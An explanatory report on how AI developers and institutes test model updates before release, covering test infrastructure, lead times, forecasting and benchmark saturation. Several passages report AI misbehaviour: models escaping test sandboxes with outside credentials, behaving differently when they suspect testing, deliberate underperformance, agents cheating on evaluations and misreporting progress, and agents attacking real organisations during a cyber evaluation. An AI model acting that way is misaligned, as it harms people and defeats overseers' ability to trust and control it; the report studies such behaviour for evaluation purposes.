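# Can the tests for an AI model be ready before each update is released?

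## What has to be ready before an update is released?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from huge quantities of text and other data, and nobody can tell from a model's design exactly what it will be able to do or how it will behave, so its developer has to test it. Testers set it exam questions, give it tasks on simulated computer networks, and check whether a determined user could get it to help with a weapon or a break-in. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation, and testing before customers or the public get the model is called pre-deployment testing. Developers report the main results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. A safety case goes further than a system card by giving a structured argument, with evidence,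 that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

Testing an update requires evaluation infrastructure, which includes tasks, simulated environments, the software that runs them, graders, human baselines and decision thresholds. Some of it takes months to build and check, while models change every few weeks. A developer whose tests lag behind must either delay the release or ship a version that its tests only partly cover.

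### What counts as an update

An update is any change to what users receive, and many updates are much smaller than a new model. OpenAI publishes two logs that show the range. *Model Release Notes* covers ChatGPT, and *Changelog* covers the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.

| Kind of update | Example | Date | Log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, API |
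| Further training | OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress | 3 October 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT |
| Edited standing instructions (the "system prompt" that a model receives before every conversation) | A more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant | 22 January 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT |
| Changed settings | Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10 January 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT |
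| New tools | Agents can operate a web browser | 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, API |
| Altered safeguards | A model can approve or deny an agent's requests for permission | 30 October 2026 | OpenAI, API |
| Different model under the same name | The name "chat-latest" points to a newer model | 7 October 2026 | OpenAI, API |
| Repair | A fix to image encoding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 25 September 2026 | OpenAI, API |
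| Rollback | OpenAI withdraws a recent version of o4-mini | 6 June 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT |

Small updates can cause problems too. In January 2026 OpenAI cut the thinking time (how long a model reasons before it answers) at two settings because users preferred faster replies. The same change lowered a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. For 25 days, people who chose Extended used a configuration that nobody had decided to release. A company can't schedule a test for an update it doesn't know it has made, so only routine checks on the live product would find it.

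The image repair came three days after the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Image scores from those three days were for the unrepaired system, which was no longer in use. Test results for "chat-latest" also go out of date, because OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind that name. A customer who tested it in August was using a different model by mid-October.

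OpenAI changed o4-mini only to improve the length of its answers. Less than a week after the change went live, the company's automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. That looks like a regression, something an earlier version did correctly or safely and the new version does not.

### From checkpoint to public release

Testing can begin during training, when the developer periodically saves the state of the model as a checkpoint. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the industry body's member companies, describes automated comparisons during training that take few resources and give early warning of a jump in ability. But scores from early checkpoints may mean little until the model has had fine-tuning, the later and narrower training that fits it for use. The checkpoint testers examine may also differ from the one the developer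 releases.

The next step is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often well before anyone outside does. Some tests belong before this step, because a model is a hazard inside the company too if it might take unexpected actions on its own or deceive its testers, or if a sophisticated attacker would want to steal it. Misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious concern mainly once access is wide, so the Frontier Model Forum puts tests for it closer to public release.

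GPT-6 Astra went through the later stages in the summer of 2026. About a month before its release, The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* described models already in testing, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had shown to politicians and regulators in Washington. OpenAI at first judged only that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its own risk framework, and it ran more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reported that Astra had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

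The release came two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on internal deployment, a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulation of the company's internal coding traffic, and results from two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, 吴 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that OpenAI released the model first to business customers in its trusted-access programme and planned to widen access through the API and to paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days.

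A staged release allows more testing while few people have access. The Frontier Model Forum says that an early release that the developer can quickly modify helps with risks that grow gradually, but does much less against sudden, severe harm. Once a model is out, developers can keep looking for problems by monitoring its use. For Astra, OpenAI checks some of the agent work that customers run through the API for signs of misalignment, and a check can stop a conversation for review.

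A released model can also need new tests even when its developer has changed nothing. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, lists outside developments among the reasons to test again. For example, someone might publish better software for running agents or a new way around the safeguards, which would let users get more out of the same model.

### The parts of a test

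In AISI's cyber tests, for example, the task is to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which is the environment. The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools and records what it does. AISI wrote its own framework for this, Inspect, and made it open source. Grading is simple because the model either captures the flag or doesn't. Answers to open-ended questions are harder to grade, so AISI has a second language model score them against an expert-written rubric. AISI calibrates this model against human experts' scores.

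A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks. Without a baseline from people or another model, a result of 60% is hard to interpret. To set a human baseline, testers have to decide how expert the participants should be, whether they may use the internet, how long they get, and how to make sure they make an effort.

Testers also need to prepare for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools or further training. If they do too little, they may conclude that the model lacks an ability when the real problem is a poor prompt. They may also overestimate the model if they tune it on the tasks they will score, so AISI keeps practice tasks and scored tasks separate.

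Someone also has to set the decision threshold, the level of ability or risk that will trigger an action. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic judged that the underlying model reached CB-1 because it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not reach CB-2 because it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

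### What a test is for

A test may measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the others, because a capable model may rarely misbehave, and a filter may stop a model that would otherwise comply with a harmful request.

The release of 9 November 2026 shows all of them on one system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, which is open to everyone. In Anthropic's test of capability, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

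To test the model's tendencies, or propensity, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model is better at hacking, so the drop presumably reflects a change in inclination rather than a loss of skill.

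Help Net Security relays that Fable 5.2's safeguard filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's. This figure doesn't measure whether an attacker can get past the filters, which Anthropic says are as robust as before.

Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of both new versions than in those of any other recent Claude model, which complicates the sandbox result. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how it behaves. This matters most for tests of propensity, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also draws on training-time monitoring, internal transcripts, outside tests and study of the model's inner workings.

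### Lead time, useful life and coverage gaps

Suppose a school decides in September to write an exam for placing pupils in an advanced maths class. The teachers draft questions, try them on older pupils, drop the ambiguous ones, and by November have marks they trust. Those two months are the lead time, the time from deciding to build a test to having trustworthy results from it. The school can then use the exam until the questions leak or nearly everyone gets full marks. That period is the exam's useful life, which for an AI test means the time during which it can still inform a release decision. When nearly everyone gets full marks, the test is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between candidates or sets an upper bound on what they can do. In January the school hands out calculators, and pupils use them every day, but nobody has yet examined a pupil with one. This is a coverage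 gap, a behaviour or use that is live, inside or outside the company, and that no test has measured for the current version.

The durations that testers publish mostly cover running the tests and leave out the time needed to build them. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum estimated that automated benchmark comparisons take days and that closer study of a model near a danger threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks, counted from when testers receive the model. In its earlier account, AISI allowed one to two weeks for a light automated round with quality checks and a report, and several weeks for a round with full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous abilities or break the safeguards. The longer round might include a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The Forum doubts that studies on this scale are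 feasible for every model and suggests running them periodically, independently of any one release.

### How fast the releases come

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its notes for the following year list, among others, GPT-5-Codex on 15 September, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. Releases came faster in the autumn. The table below leaves out image, voice and specialist models. Its first four dates are from OpenAI's release list, and the last is from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

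| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 22 |

Three versions of Sol came out within eight weeks, the first two a week apart. At its old speed, AISI's light round of testing would barely have fitted into that week.

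Developers have somewhat more time for testing than the gaps between releases, because they can test the next model while launching the current one. Astra was in testing about a month before its release. Small updates also need less work. The Frontier Model Forum considers quick comparisons often sufficient for a model that improves only incrementally on one that has already had a full assessment. But establishing that an update is small also requires a test.

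The research organisation Epoch AI found that the top model on its capabilities index kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern in the autumn. By the time its successor arrived, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it on some coding benchmarks, as Mynavi News reported. Any test that compares a new model with the best existing one therefore typically needs a new point of comparison about every seven weeks.

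### Three senses of "ready"

When a developer says the tests are ready, they may mean only that the tasks, harness and grader run from start to finish and produce a number.

Saying that the tests have been validated is a stronger claim, because it means someone has checked that the scores track what they are meant to measure. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It also said that how far light tests can stand in for heavier ones is a key open question, since a light test may miss a danger that experts would have found. Surprising scores also warrant suspicion. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when a model does unexpectedly badly, the test setup may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

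A valid test result is of little use for a release decision if it reaches the people deciding too late. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were found before the public had the model, whereas monitoring caught the fault in o4-mini in June 2025 only after the faulty version had been live for days.

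Getting results to decision-makers in time depends partly on how developers organise the work. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most leading developers keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model, and that some write down their methods and scoring criteria before an assessment begins, which makes it harder to change the pass mark afterwards. Some also put in place safeguards designed to be sufficient for any result the tests might return, and finish the detailed assessment during a limited deployment. This moves the deadline from the first release to the wider one, but its safety depends on how well the developer has guessed the worst possible result.

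## How much of the testing can be built before the model exists?

A test team can finish building most of what it needs before the next model exists. Using models that are already out, it can write the harness, build the simulated computers, record human baselines, draft the grading rules and agree on thresholds. It can't yet work out how to get the best performance from the new model, attack safeguards that the developer hasn't finished, or observe how the model tends to behave.

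### What can come early and what must wait

In the table below, a task container is a sealed software package that holds the simulated computer for one task and runs the same way on any machine.

| Part | Early work | What has to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Write and debug it on existing models | Connecting the new model and allowing for longer runs |
| Task containers | Build and isolate the simulated computers | Fixing flaws that only a stronger model exposes |
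| Human baselines | Recruit people and record their scores | Nothing, unless the tasks change |
| Grading rules | Write the rubric and check the automatic grader against people | Checking both on the new model's answers |
| Thresholds | Decide which result triggers which action | Judging results close to the line |
| Elicitation | Prepare practice tasks and a list of methods | Finding the prompts, tools and budgets that suit this model |
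| New tools and input types | Ask experts what harm they could make easier | Almost all of the testing |
| Final safeguards | Plan the attacks | Attacking the finished filters and model together |
| Tendencies | Write the scenarios | All of the results |

Human baselines and human uplift studies are the best candidates for early work, because they take a long time and their results don't depend on the new model. AISI uses uplift studies to learn what level of ability would be a concern, and can then track that level with cheaper automated tests. Baselines from other models become outdated sooner, as better models arrive, so AISI periodically runs its tests on public models to update them.

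Grading rules are provisional until the new model has answered some questions. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. It recommends scoring every model by the same rules but says evaluators may have to revise a rubric once they see the first answers. A team that revises its rubric also has to rescore the previous model's answers so that it can still compare the two models.

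NAAIMES is less strict about prompts. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may have to adjust the prompt for each one. This is the main reason elicitation has to wait until the model exists.

Capability tests can run before the final safeguards are ready. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who keep a version of a model for testing, with reduced safety restrictions and sometimes extra training in the dangerous skill. Testers can use it to measure what a determined attacker might get out of the model while other staff are still building the filters. The finished safeguards need their own test, and AISI has published a template of questions that developers can use to plan it well before the filters are finished.

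A team testing a model's tendencies can reuse old scenarios but not old results. In Anthropic's sandbox test, assuming that Mythos 5.2 would behave like Mythos 5.1 would have been wrong by a factor of nearly seven. That error would have overstated the risk, but it could as easily have understated it.

Ordinary benchmarks may miss the effects of new tools and input types. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a new input type that makes a model more useful in a biology laboratory, which could justify a thorough assessment even if the model's general scores are below those of the best models. Other additions, such as basic computer use, may need no extra testing if they don't give an attacker anything new. Experts can start assessing whether a feature would do so as soon as the developer decides to add it.

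The parts of testing that have to wait for the model also have the least settled methods. The NAAIMES guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, tendencies and agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own). When AISI reported on the network's discussions in early 2026, there was still no agreed way to test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network planned after its July meeting in Seoul to work on further guidance, particularly on agents. So a team may have to settle on a method and produce a result in the same short period.

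### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

AISI's tools show how much a team can build in advance. The Inspect framework, open source since 2024, lets a team write a test once and run it on many different models, with the same scoring and detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires contributors to build their tests in Inspect and follow one code template, which should make it easier for someone else to run a test months after its author wrote it.

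Serious testing needs a good deal more than Inspect, and AISI noted that most teams build the rest from scratch. On 18 June 2026 it released its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the whole arrangement with links to the open-source code where it exists. The Playbook divides the work into five layers:

- Evaluate is the framework for writing and running the tests.
- Isolate keeps a model under test from reaching anything it shouldn't, with stricter containment for riskier work.
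- Connect handles the calls to the companies that provide the models, so that the organisation can audit them and control their cost.
- Run gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- Scale allows a team to host the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on supercomputers.

A team can build all of this before the next model exists. Isolation is the layer most likely to need more work later. AISI classifies it by the tools a model may use, the protection of the computer that hosts it, and network access. A team can choose these settings early, but a more capable model may need stricter ones. AISI was still improving the security of its own tests in October 2026.

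Sharing this equipment can save a lot of time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar problems, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. It cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", in particular secure sandboxes for agents. METR, another independent testing organisation, built its cloud testing platform on top of Inspect.

The time saved is mostly engineering time. Somebody still has to check that a test measures the danger in question. A model may also have seen the questions from ready-made public tests in training and score higher than it would on new ones. NAAIMES suggests keeping the questions or the answers private, so a team that needs a trustworthy result will probably have to write some of its own questions.

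### Rehearsing on old models and checkpoints

A sensible team starts by running its full set of tests on the previous model. This gives it a score to compare with the new model's, shows how long the whole process takes, and reveals bugs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that bugs are common in tests of agents because these tests depend on many pieces of software.

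But a rehearsal can only test the parts of a task that the old model reaches. AISI has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models it tested could finish the attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), so a rehearsal with a smaller budget would have left the last steps untested. For tasks like this, the team needs a person to complete the whole task before it can trust the environment.

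The next stage happens while the new model is being trained. The team first decides which training runs to watch. The Frontier Model Forum's criteria include the amount of computing power, a major change in the design or training method, and a plan to launch the result as a leading product. The team then runs quick tests on checkpoints and looks for what the Forum calls leading indicators, which are signs that the model is improving faster than expected.

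One such indicator is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If perplexity on biology papers falls sharply, the model has probably learned a lot of biology, and testers can see this before the model can take an ordinary exam. Other indicators come from benchmarks, including tasks that give partial credit. A model that completes four steps of a ten-step attack has failed the task, but it is closer to success than one that completes one step. By April 2025, some developers had begun to build dashboards that show these measures in real time, though the Forum said this was not yet established practice.

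If the indicators rise sharply in a risky area, the team investigates immediately. If further tests confirm the problem, the developer can tighten security for the rest of training and add protections before its own staff start using the model.

Testers would save more time if they could do the full assessment on a late checkpoint and then show that the released model was close enough for the results to carry over. In 2025, some developers were exploring ways to do this by testing a nearby checkpoint thoroughly and using automated measures to verify that later changes stayed within set limits. The Forum judged that these techniques "are not yet reliable". Checkpoint testing can therefore give a warning and help the team practise, but the main capability tests still have to run on the final model or one very much like it.

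Even a well-rehearsed team needs time after it receives that model. The Forum estimates that testing a model near a danger threshold takes up to a couple of weeks if the tests already exist. This includes automated and manual tests, technical analysis, expert review and sometimes repeated attempts to improve the elicitation. AISI works in tiers and starts each one only if the tier before has turned up something worrying or surprising. In its 2024 plan, the standard round, which adds manual work and some expert attacks, took one to two weeks on top of the light automated round. Both rounds together would take two to four weeks, or longer if the model went on to the most intensive tier. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's releases were one to four weeks apart.

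### Fixing thresholds in advance

In 2024, AISI aimed to attach a set of tests to each dangerous capability and define in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. In advice that AISI summarised in July 2026, France's AI evaluation institute tells evaluators with limited time to start by asking which results would change the next step, so tests that couldn't change any decision can wait.

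Thresholds can also trigger more testing instead of a release decision. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers may set an amount of improvement or a period of time after which they do a full assessment, even if the model seems far from dangerous. This protects against a sudden jump in capability that the quick tests missed.

The Forum notes that testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it, so a team that commits to every detail in advance may be stuck with a bad method. A reasonable compromise is to fix the thresholds in advance but allow changes to the method, as long as the team records each change and its effect on the score. NAAIMES calls for such records when evaluators adjust their prompts or rubrics.

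### Forecasting the next model's scores

To build tests of the right difficulty, a team needs some idea of how good the next model will be. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict how agents would score at the start of 2026 on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Cybench (security challenges) and RE-Bench (research engineering tasks in machine learning).

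Their method has two steps. The first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. Elo ratings come from chess, and here they come from a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The second step predicts the benchmark score from the rating:

rating = a × release date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve, so scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. For RE-Bench, the researchers stretched the curve to a maximum of 1.67, because a score of 1 is only the human expert baseline. They fitted the straight line to the best models at each date and the curve to all the models they had. These fits gave the numbers a, b, c and d.

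They checked the method on 38 older models by fitting it to the earlier ones and predicting the scores of the later ones. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a forecast made directly from the release date. Replacing the Elo rating with a summary of the model's scores on other benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the researchers didn't use this version for the agent forecasts because those scores weren't available for all of the leading models.

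They then made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. The weak version used one simple agent with a few basic tools, while the strong version also used the best published scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, weak elicitation | January 2026, strong elicitation | Forecast for a very high score | 95% interval for that date |
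| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.0 around December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume strong elicitation.

The SWE-bench forecast turned out somewhat too high. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, as the last milestone for this benchmark before January 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%, about six points below the forecast of 87%. That is within the method's typical error, even though the forecast covered eleven months and some of the earlier checks covered only two. This single result can't show whether the method works for Cybench or RE-Bench. It also isn't a fair check on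 the 54% forecast, which was for a simple agent without extra computing power.

A forecast of this quality is useful for choosing how hard to make a test. Someone who read the 87% forecast in February 2025 could see that SWE-bench Verified would soon have little room left for higher scores, and could start on a harder replacement. Such forecasts are much less useful for scheduling. The interval for RE-Bench covers nearly eight years, so a team that wants a harder test ready in time would have to start immediately or guess when to start. Even a perfect forecast of a score wouldn't be enough to predict how dangerous a model will be. The Frontier Model Forum says that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given improvement on a benchmark will translate into real-world ability.

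### Safety margins and elicitation gains

Testers won't find everything a model can do, so they can leave a safety margin by setting the test score that triggers an alarm below the level they consider dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing for users getting more out of a model after release, because they often find new prompts and tools within months. It also suggests treating a test result as valid only for a limited time.

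AISI has measured one kind of elicitation gain that bears on how big the margin should be, the gain from letting an agent work for longer. Testers usually cap the number of tokens that an agent can use on a task. Until late 2025 a low cap did little harm, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reported that newer models kept improving with larger budgets, and that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

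AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from around the start of July 2026, expresses the gain from using more tokens as a time horizon. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

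Suppose a developer considers a horizon of 8 hours dangerous and sets its alarm at 4 hours to leave a safety margin. It tests a model with 2.5 million tokens and measures a horizon of 2 hours. Because this is below the alarm level, the developer releases the model. A user then gives the same model 50 million tokens, and its horizon rises to 14 hours, well past the danger level.

To allow for a sevenfold gain from the bigger budget, the developer would have had to set the alarm for the small-budget test at 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.1 hours, and the measured 2 hours would have triggered it. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons measured with the small budget doubled every 4.7 months. A sevenfold gain is about 2.8 doublings, so the bigger budget raised the measured horizon about as much as 13 months of model progress would have.

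An attacker could easily afford this. In the March tests, AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive. Testers pay more because they have to run many tasks several times each.

Reusing the gain measured on the previous model as the margin for the next one is convenient but risky, because AISI found that newer models get more out of extra tokens than older ones do. One weaker model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a sixfold gain. A developer using that figure would have set the alarm at 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.3 hours, and a model just under the alarm with a sevenfold gain could still have reached more than 9 hours with the larger budget. These estimates are rough, so the difference between six and seven may not mean much, but a margin with nothing to spare is a bad idea when the gain is growing.

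The better solution is to test the new model with several token budgets and see whether its score has stopped rising. AISI now does this, and is also trying to predict the results of runs with large budgets from runs with smaller ones. A team can reserve computing power in advance, but it can't know how much is enough until it has the model. The amount needed also depends on the subject. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it works.

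### The behaviour nobody built a test for

All of this preparation is for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One could object that the dangerous behaviour will be one nobody thought to test for, and that a large set of finished tests mostly gives people false confidence.

Recent events give this objection some support. In the summer of 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, which was meant to measure how well the agents could hack. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software that other people rely on. On 28 September AISI published a new evaluation that tests in simulation whether models carry out unsanctioned attacks of this kind. The dedicated test appears to have come only after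 the behaviour had shown up in another evaluation.

Still, AISI noticed the behaviour during a test that it had built for something else. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which weren't built to look for it. Agents in a realistic environment can do things that the test's author didn't expect, and the logs will contain them. The new evaluation also came out less than ten weeks after the incident report, which is quick for a new test. Already having the harness and simulated environments presumably helped.

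The objection is a good argument against relying on scores. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that two models with the same pass rate can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. A team that looks only at the pass rate won't notice the difference. The objection is a weaker argument against building the tests early, because a team that has finished its routine work has more time to look for surprises.

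Some of that time should go to open-ended testing. AISI has experts give a model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets and how. The experts don't have to specify the dangerous behaviour beforehand, but they still choose the goals and may choose the wrong ones. The rest of the time should go to reading transcripts of what the agents did. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. A team can install it and practise on old transcripts, but the transcripts it needs to review don't exist until the new model has run.

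## How quickly do test suites go out of date, and can they be replaced in time?

A test suite built early can be out of date before the model is ready. Newer models may pass nearly everything in it, its answers may have ended up in training data, or someone may discover that many of its tasks never worked. Each of these happened to a well-known suite in 2026, and one recommended replacement lasted less than five months.

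### Running out of hard tasks

METR's suite of software tasks shows saturation clearly because its scale has a visible end. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, as AISI does, but usually at a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the results, explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form:

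P(success) = σ(b × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t = h, the part in brackets is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks when METR tested it in February 2026, as Lee explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR estimated h at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so part of the apparent jump over earlier models may have been noise.

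In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. On 8 May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The suite was then just over three months old. METR (2026) had released it on 29 January, with 228 tasks instead of the previous 170, and 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

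A mathematics test also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after the launch.

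A nearly saturated suite still has some uses. METR said that its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, and a developer can require 80% success instead of 50%, which leaves more room to measure improvement. For a release decision, the main loss is the upper bound on what the model can do, because a developer can't use the suite to argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability unless the model fails some of the tasks.

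### Leaked answers and broken tasks

Saturation is visible in the scores, but a suite with leaked answers or faulty tasks can produce normal-looking scores for a long time, as SWE-bench Verified did. In this benchmark, the model gets a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code as it was before the repair. It then writes a fix and succeeds if the fix passes a hidden set of software tests.

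To make SWE-bench Verified reliable, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems in 2024, with three experts on each, and kept 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the benchmark rather than the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit that followed. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved over 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

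Some hidden tests require details that are not in the bug report. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for repairs that the report doesn't include.

That is 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who had never seen the answers would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best models already scored 81%. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a score of 87% for January 2026, which was above this practical limit.

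Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a setting it had memorized from the release notes of Django, the software project the problem came from. The hidden tests required this setting, but the problem never explicitly asked for it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models for memorized material, with up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone.

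On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By early July OpenAI had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running its tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, classified 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

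The faults can raise or lower scores, because some tasks accept incomplete fixes and others reject correct ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 sound ones remain, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks that the engineers considered broken. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 were.

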